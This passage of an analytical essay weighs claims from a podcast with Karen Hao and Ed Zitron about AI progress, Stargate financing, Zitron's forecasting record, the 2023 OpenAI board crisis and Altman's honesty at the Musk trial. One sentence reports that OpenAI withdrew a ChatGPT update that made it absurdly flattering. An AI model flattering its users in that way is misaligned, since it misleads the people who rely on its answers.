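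Progress in mathematics has been even more dramatic. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which is more than from 1992 to 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The VP versus VNP problem is an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP and had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions that a computer can check line by line.

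None of this had happened when Zitron said that he saw no real evidence for AGI, but the trend behind Amodei's argument was already visible, and Zitron's later claim that models had stopped improving was wrong. The results also show that the people in the echo chamber predicted the technology's progress better than many of those outside it, which Hao's account leaves out.

These results don't show that AGI has arrived, even if paid work is the test. The best agent still fell short on nearly six in ten freelance projects. The projects were also self-contained computer jobs, whereas much of what a nurse or a site manager does can't be sent as a file. Proofs are a favourable case too, because a computer can check them, so a developer can give a model endless practice with reliable marks. Nobody has a checker like that for a good novel or a sensible hiring decision. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk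 is on a prediction rampage*, similarly complains that machines still make things up and can't write a Pulitzer-worthy novel. He also recalls that in April 2024 Musk expected AI smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 Musk predicted superhuman AI for anything digital by the end of 2027.

It is now reasonable to believe that AGI is possible and may be near. Confidence that it will arrive in a particular year, or that it will lead to utopia or extinction, is harder to justify, and AI's ability to prove theorems is weak evidence about these questions.

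### Stargate since the podcast

Zitron said on the podcast that the AI trade was starting "to collapse a bit", citing Bloomberg's report on Stargate. According to PYMNTS, Bloomberg had found that SoftBank still had no template for financing the projects and had held no detailed talks with banks or investors. Although SoftBank's fundraising had slowed, *$100B Stargate AI Project From OpenAI and SoftBank Stalls* (Abdullahi, 2025) reported the same day that construction of the first site, in Abilene, Texas, was still going ahead under Oracle.

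A lot of borrowing followed the expansion announced that September. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Seeks Record Loan of Up to $40 Billion for OpenAI Stake* (2026) reported that in March 2026 SoftBank was seeking a 12-month loan of up to $40 billion, mostly to pay for its investment in OpenAI. In July ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) relayed a trade report that the project faced serious risks and that its organisers had yet to prove they could turn the plan into working data centres.

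Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* that in August OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company. Running continuously at that power, the campus would use about 88 terawatt-hours a year, or 18 per cent of what all the world's data centres used in 2025. Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* ranks the Abilene campus first among data centre projects under construction in Texas. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that another site, under construction in New Mexico, will hold as much computing power by late 2028 as 5.1 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that was standard for training large models in 2023.

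On 20 November 2026, Oracle said it had raised all the money it needed to deliver its OpenAI contract, through share and bond sales that month and supplier financing, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). Anthropic had gone public the day before, raising about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called *the biggest IPO ever*. The AI trade may still collapse, but the collapse did not begin in May 2025.

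### Altman's optimism as a warning sign

Hao says that when Altman sounds most optimistic in public, something is going wrong. Her best example is from January 2025, when he wrote that OpenAI was looking beyond AGI to superintelligence. The company had just lost a string of executives, including Sutskever and Mira Murati, who had been running it day to day, and its research wasn't moving as fast as the company needed. Zitron reads a post from 15 April in which Altman says the team is "executing just ridiculously well at so many things". Hao calls it a perfect example but doesn't say what was going wrong that month.

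Altman's boasts are useful as a warning only if he boasts more when there is trouble than when there isn't. That is, the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{boast} \mid \text{trouble})}{P(\text{boast} \mid \text{no trouble})}$$

has to be well above 1. Hao has evidence only for the top half. She noticed the boasts while she was reporting on things that had gone badly, and she hasn't counted the ones he made when things were going well. Altman boasts often, and a company growing as fast as OpenAI nearly always has some trouble. In the two weeks after the April post, OpenAI released a strong new reasoning model, o3, and withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT absurdly flattering. The post could be matched with either.

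Zitron's other example was Altman's cheerful post about Abilene on 7 May, a week before the episode. Reading that post as a warning about Abilene turned out to be wrong. It makes more sense to treat Altman's optimism as very weak evidence than as bad news.

### Zitron's record

Dan Luu, a software engineer who used to work at Google, has done the fullest check on Zitron's own forecasts. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, he compared the claims about the future in Zitron's talks and writing with what happened. He left out statements that were already false when Zitron made them. Luu discloses that his financial interests are mostly index funds and says he has never been strongly for or against AI progress.

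He works through one case in detail. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow, so they were pushing AI into everything out of desperation. These are the revenues that Luu gives:

| Company | 2023 | 2025 | Growth in first half of 2026, year on year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $135 billion | $201 billion | 30% |
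| Alphabet (Google) | $307 billion | $403 billion | 23% |
| Microsoft | $228 billion | $305 billion | 18% |

Luu objects to Zitron's reasoning as well as the result. Zitron supported his claim about Meta with an outside firm's estimate of Facebook's users, when he could have looked at Meta's revenue or profit.

Tsai (2026), in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions*, quotes more of the list. Zitron expected the coding company Cursor to sell for a low price and thought $10 billion implausible, but it sold for $60 billion. Asked when the AI bubble would pop, he said "No later than Q2 2026". Luu found wrong predictions up to November 2025, and says most of the later ones he saw either can't be tested or haven't reached their deadlines.

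Luu's audit is limited by how he chose its subject. For an earlier study of futurists, he used a list compiled by Wikipedia's editors, which protected him against picking easy targets. This time he chose Zitron for his prominence, and any writer that prolific will have made plenty of bad predictions. But several of the failures concern Zitron's central claims, so they are hard to attribute to unlucky selection.

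### The bubble argument now

On 20 November 2026, nearly five months after his deadline, Zitron wrote that the bubble was "yet to burst" but that the burst was clearly coming. His case now depends mostly on debts. In *The Rot-Bomb Bubble*, Zitron (2026) cites a Federal Reserve report that large technology companies have over $3 trillion in commitments that don't appear on their balance sheets, such as leases that haven't started. He adds $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend and $718 billion that OpenAI owes Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle for future computing, for a total of about $4.6 trillion.

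Zitron counts some of the same money twice in that total. OpenAI will pay Oracle for computing, and Oracle will use the money to pay for the data centres that supply it, but he includes both debts. Oracle is still in real danger, because it has to pay its landlords even if OpenAI can't pay Oracle. Microsoft is exposed too. By Zitron's figures, OpenAI supplied $24.1 billion of Microsoft's roughly $34 billion in AI revenue last financial year, while Microsoft spent about $115 billion on capital investment.

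OpenAI doesn't yet earn enough to cover such bills. In March 2026 it reported revenue of $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year, and it planned to spend at least $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to the Miami Herald. Investors are making up the difference. The Argument cites an Epoch AI analysis that found OpenAI made money running GPT-5, but not enough to recover the cost of developing it before the next model replaced it. One reader Tsai quotes adds that heavy users may move to cheaper open models, which would leave the leading companies unable to meet their commitments.

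Zitron weakens this case by overstating it. Heer, in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, notes his estimate that language models are really "a $30 billion-a-year industry". By April 2026, the combined reported revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded $50 billion a year. Zitron suspects that such figures are false, but The Argument points out that he has no proof, and that he can't easily ask whether honest revenues would cover the debts if he won't accept any revenues as honest. Zitron (2026) also makes an arithmetic error in *AI Is Slowing Down*, where he multiplies 190 gigawatts of planned data centres by $80 billion to $100 billion per gigawatt and gets $9.5 trillion to $15 trillion. The correct range is $15.2 trillion to $19 trillion, which would have supported his case better.

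Zitron could have argued that investors were paying too much for AI without denying that it was improving. The internet became as important as its promoters said it would, but many people who bought internet shares in 1999 still lost money. The June article does include a figure that can be checked later. Zitron says the industry needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030 to survive.

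## Sam Altman and the 2023 board crisis

Hao thinks Altman's greatest skill is raising money on that scale. On Better Offline she calls him a once-in-a-generation storyteller with "a loose relationship with the truth". He is most persuasive in small meetings, where he works out what the other person wants and tells them what they need to hear. People who share his aims find him an extraordinary ally, while those who don't fear he will persuade everyone else. Nobody she interviewed could fully explain what he believes, even if they had worked closely with him. She thinks this is deliberate, though he would leave the same impression if he often changed his mind.

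Zitron isn't convinced that Altman is exceptional. After reading the book, he still doesn't know why anyone considers Altman brilliant, and he doesn't find him clever or eloquent in public. He suggests Altman may be a symptom of a system in which powerful people act on the advice of the last intelligent-seeming person they talked to. Hao partly agrees. She says people assume that a rich man is worth listening to, and that many of Altman's allies have in fact become much richer.

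Public interviews are a poor test of Altman, whose talent is for private meetings. His fundraising is a better test, but he raised most of the money after ChatGPT, when almost any chief executive of OpenAI could have found investors. Microsoft's first $1 billion is stronger evidence for Hao's view of him, because OpenAI had almost nothing to sell in 2019. But Amodei, who by her account cared only about the science when he started Anthropic, raised about $81 billion when he took the company public in November 2026. Altman may well be unusually good at raising money, but an AI company doesn't seem to need a once-in-a-generation storyteller to attract investors.

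### The GPT-3 decision and the quarrel with Amodei

Hao's fullest example of Altman at work is the making of GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020. In her account, Amodei decided to use 10,000 chips, up from "a couple dozen chips" for GPT-2. He wanted OpenAI to get so far ahead that it would have time to study the new model's dangers before anyone else could build one. Altman told him it was a brilliant idea. Once the model existed, Altman wanted to release it, or to give it to Microsoft, which needed something exciting to justify the first billion dollars it had invested in OpenAI. Amodei came to feel that Altman had used his work to speed up a race that Amodei had meant to slow down.

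The figure of 10,000 is plausible. In May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips, though OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 says only that the company used part of a Microsoft cluster. Training took about $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. In a 2021 study, David Patterson and colleagues at Google and Berkeley assumed that each chip managed 24.6 trillion useful operations a second, which gives

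$$\frac{3.14 \times 10^{23}}{10{,}000 \times 2.46 \times 10^{13}} \approx 1.28 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 14.8 \text{ days}.$$

With 1,000 chips, OpenAI could have trained the same model in about five months.

Hao's figure of "a couple dozen" chips for GPT-2 looks too low. Press reports in 2019 said that OpenAI had used 256 cores of Google's TPU chips, which is 128 chips, or 32 of the four-chip boards that Google rented out. Her figure is roughly right for boards. The number of chips mostly determines how long training takes, so model size is a better measure of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-3. It grew from 1.5 billion parameters to 175 billion, or about 117 times.

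On Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, Amodei denied that he had left OpenAI because of the Microsoft deal or because he objected to selling the technology. He had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He said he left because it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision when you could pursue your own with people you trust. When OpenAI began to sell access to GPT-3 in June 2020, it said that the revenue would help to pay for research and safety work, and that running the model on its own servers would let it cut off people who misused it. Microsoft got an exclusive licence that September, and Amodei left in December.

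Amodei has a reason to play down any objection to commercializing AI, since Anthropic now depends on it. Even so, his account is hard to reconcile with the idea that he simply wanted to keep GPT-3 in the lab. It is consistent with a dispute over timing and whether he could trust Altman, which may be all Hao's sources meant.

In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever recalled that Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought these demands were unfair and blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. So the quarrel was partly about who would be in charge, which Hao doesn't mention on the podcast.

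Amodei's plan also had a weakness unrelated to Altman. A lead gives the leader more time only if it is willing to wait and its rivals don't learn how it got ahead. OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, with Amodei as the last-named author, and the paper showed every competitor that scaling worked. Amodei does seem to have meant what he said about waiting. In 2022 Anthropic finished an early version of Claude and held it back, partly to avoid speeding up the race, but OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Hao is right to hold both men responsible for the acceleration.

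### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They were Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

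That weekend, probably on Saturday, the directors discussed a merger with OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Toner told the board of a proposal for Anthropic to take over OpenAI's leadership, though he didn't know which side had suggested it. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, joined a call with the directors. Anthropic's side was excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive.

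Sutskever also described a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return. He recalled Toner replying that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. Her answer makes some sense for a nonprofit that exists to benefit humanity, but it was unlikely to reassure the staff.

On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. On Monday Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the whole board resigned. Sutskever signed too. He had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. By late Tuesday Altman had a deal to return. D'Angelo stayed on the board, Toner and McCauley left, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman.

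### Loyalty or money

Zitron thinks the employees mostly wanted to save their tender offer. OpenAI was a private company, so they couldn't sell their stakes on a stock exchange and had to wait for it to arrange a sale to investors. According to press reports at the time, a sale led by the investment firm Thrive Capital would have valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. Without Altman, investors might have withdrawn or offered much less.

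Hao says some employees had already committed the money they expected from the sale, including one who had made a down payment on a house. Losing the sale was an immediate threat to their finances, especially given the cost of living near San Francisco.

Hao doesn't accept that money was the primary motive, because every employee made a different calculation. Some were loyal to Altman. Others believed in AGI and feared that their work would be scrapped, or thought that OpenAI couldn't raise enough capital without him. But she says practical concerns mattered more than personal loyalty for most of those she interviewed, which brings her fairly close to Zitron's view.

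Employees could have had good reason to sign the letter out of devotion to Altman, financial need, or reluctance to be the only person on their team who hadn't, so the letter alone doesn't show what motivated them. Their threat to leave was also less risky than it looked, because Microsoft had promised them all jobs.

Hao thinks the number of people who have since left is better evidence of employees' loyalty than the signatures are. Her view has some merit, since OpenAI reportedly completed the share sale early in 2024, and anyone who had stayed only for the sale could then leave. But an employee who admired Altman could also take the money and start a company, or just rest. When Murati and two senior researchers left in September 2024, Altman called the departures amicable and uncoordinated, and described the jobs as "relentless" and "all-consuming", according to Fortune (2024). Altman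 had an interest in describing the departures this way, but people do leave jobs like those because they are tired.

Two of the most famous departures, Sutskever's and Murati's, give little support to Hao's argument. They had supplied much of the case against Altman, so their leaving is no evidence about the hundreds who wanted him back. Sutskever says he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company.

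A fair test would compare OpenAI's staff retention with its competitors'. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had kept 67 per cent of its recent hires, compared with 80 per cent at Anthropic, 78 per cent at Google DeepMind and 64 per cent at Meta. OpenAI kept a smaller share than its closest rivals, but its retention was not unusually bad for a large technology company. These figures don't separate employees who signed the letter from those who joined later, so they support Hao only weakly.

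### Sutskever's memo

Before the dismissal, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, using a disappearing email. He feared that if Altman heard about the discussions, he would find a way to make them go away. Sutskever wanted Altman dismissed and had been considering it for at least a year, but he had to wait until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman.

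OpenAI's lawyer asked him how he knew what he had written. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and so did many of the claims:

| Claim in the memo | How Sutskever knew | Whom he didn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misreported the legal advice on a safety review | Murati told him | Jason Kwon, the lawyer involved |
| Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | Murati told him what another executive, Brad Lightcap, had said | Lightcap |
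| Altman set Daniela Amodei against Murati | Murati told him | not stated |
| Altman gave him and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting accounts of how the company would be run | He was one of the two people | not applicable |

Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him to check with the people named. The claim about Y Combinator is disputed. Paul Graham, who co-founded the firm, said in 2024 that it had asked Altman to choose between his two jobs and had not fired him. Sutskever testified that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and that an inexperienced board had rushed the process, but he said he had learned no facts since then that changed his view.

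His testimony is more credible because he had little to gain from it. He still owns about $7 billion in OpenAI shares, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk loses case against Sam Altman over OpenAI's overhaul*, and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. But the memo should be treated largely as Murati's evidence, so it adds little independent support to what she later said.

### Altman's honesty on trial

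Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by turning a charity into a business. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, based much of the case on Altman's character. "If you don't believe him, they cannot win," he told the jury, according to a Reuters report published by The Standard.

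In a recorded deposition, Murati was asked whether she had thought Altman was honest by the autumn of 2023. She paused for a long time and answered, "Not always." According to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, which relays a report by The Verge, she testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department saw no need for the company's safety board to review a new model, apparently GPT-4 Turbo. She checked with Kwon, who gave a different account. She said "No" when asked whether Altman had been telling the truth.

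This is a specific statement that someone checked at the time. Altman may still have misunderstood Kwon, and Murati herself called the difference a "misalignment". She now runs a rival company, Thinking Machines Lab, as Dupré notes in *Under Oath*. She publicly supported Altman's return in 2023, although her complaints had helped to remove him. During the crisis he texted her to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and Fortune (2026) quotes her reply: "Sam this is very bad." Murati seems to have distrusted Altman but still wanted him back, so she doesn't fit Hao's division between people who think he is the greatest asset and people who think he is the greatest threat.

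According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), the former directors testified that they had removed Altman over his "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight". Toner had already given examples on a podcast in 2024, saying that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman hadn't told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. The directors' complaints are useful additional evidence because they don't depend on Murati.

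On cross-examination, Molo first asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman replied, "I believe so." He also testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and didn't believe he had misled people in business. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, said Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings. Taylor said Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest. Both men may be right about their own experience. If Hao is right that Altman tells each person what they need to hear, some colleagues would never catch him contradicting himself.

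The jury heard nothing about the findings of OpenAI's investigation. After Altman's return, the new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine his dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm blamed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, and found that concerns about product safety or the company's finances had not caused the dismissal. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The summary didn't address whether Altman had told the directors the truth, and OpenAI hasn't published the full report. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), barred OpenAI's witnesses from telling the jury that a prominent law firm had investigated independently. She said this would require a mini-trial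 about the investigation.

On 18 May the jury rejected Musk's claims after about two hours. It found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict (OPB, 2026, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*). Molo had said that OpenAI couldn't win unless the jury believed Altman. But the deadline was the first question on the verdict form, so the jurors never ruled on the allegations or had to decide whether they believed him. Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder, 2026).

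The court therefore did not decide whether Altman had been candid. But Hao's phrase "a loose relationship with the truth" has held up well. Several people who worked closely with him have now said much the same under oath, and at least some of them were describing what he had told them directly. The evidence that he habitually told different people different things is stronger than the evidence that he planned to deceive them.

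### Altman as a manager

Hao says Altman hates conflict, so he agrees with every team even when the teams disagree with one another, which causes chaos. She thinks this also explains why OpenAI releases so many products. Altman won't tell one team to wait while another has its "moment in the sun", so every team gets to launch. Her example is December 2024, when OpenAI promised twelve days of announcements. Zitron says only about four of the products were really new.

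Murati described a similar company in September 2022, in a memo to Altman alone. OpenAI talked about focus, she wrote, but "our approach is do-everything and do it fast". She complained that constant panic about projects, people and goals was causing "chaos and churn". The memo is valuable because she wrote it more than a year before the board crisis, when she had no lawsuit or rival company to think about. She also wrote it two months before ChatGPT came out, so the product's surprise success cannot be the only reason OpenAI became chaotic.

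But Murati's diagnosis differs from Hao's. A manager who can't say no, as Hao describes Altman, lets his teams start too much, while the panic Murati described suggests pressure to do more. Altman could have both faults. Hao's diagnosis best fits the conflicting assurances to Sutskever and Pachocki and the failure to answer Amodei's demands.

Competition is another plausible reason for the rush. By 2024 OpenAI faced strong models from Google and Anthropic, so even a chief executive who loved conflict might have hurried. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reports complaints from some employees that the company launched o1 too early, which fit either explanation.

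Hao applies the same theory to Fidji Simo, who had run the grocery delivery company Instacart and whom OpenAI had named chief executive of applications a week before the episode came out. Hao guessed, but hadn't checked by reporting, that Altman had tried to run daily operations after Murati left, had done it badly, and was now handing them to someone else. According to Сизов (2026), in *Фіджі Сімо залишає посаду №2 в OpenAI*, Simo took charge of the business and product side, with the chief operating officer and the finance chief reporting to her, while Altman concentrated on research, computing and safety. That is consistent with Hao's guess, but founders of fast-growing companies often hire someone to run operations, even when they are good managers themselves.

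Simo went on medical leave in April 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job* that she gave up the job in July to become a part-time adviser, because a chronic illness affecting her heart rate and blood flow had become much worse. OpenAI split her duties three ways. Brockman, who had taken over product strategy during her leave, now oversaw both ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. Because Simo left for health reasons, her departure is not evidence of what Altman is like to work for.
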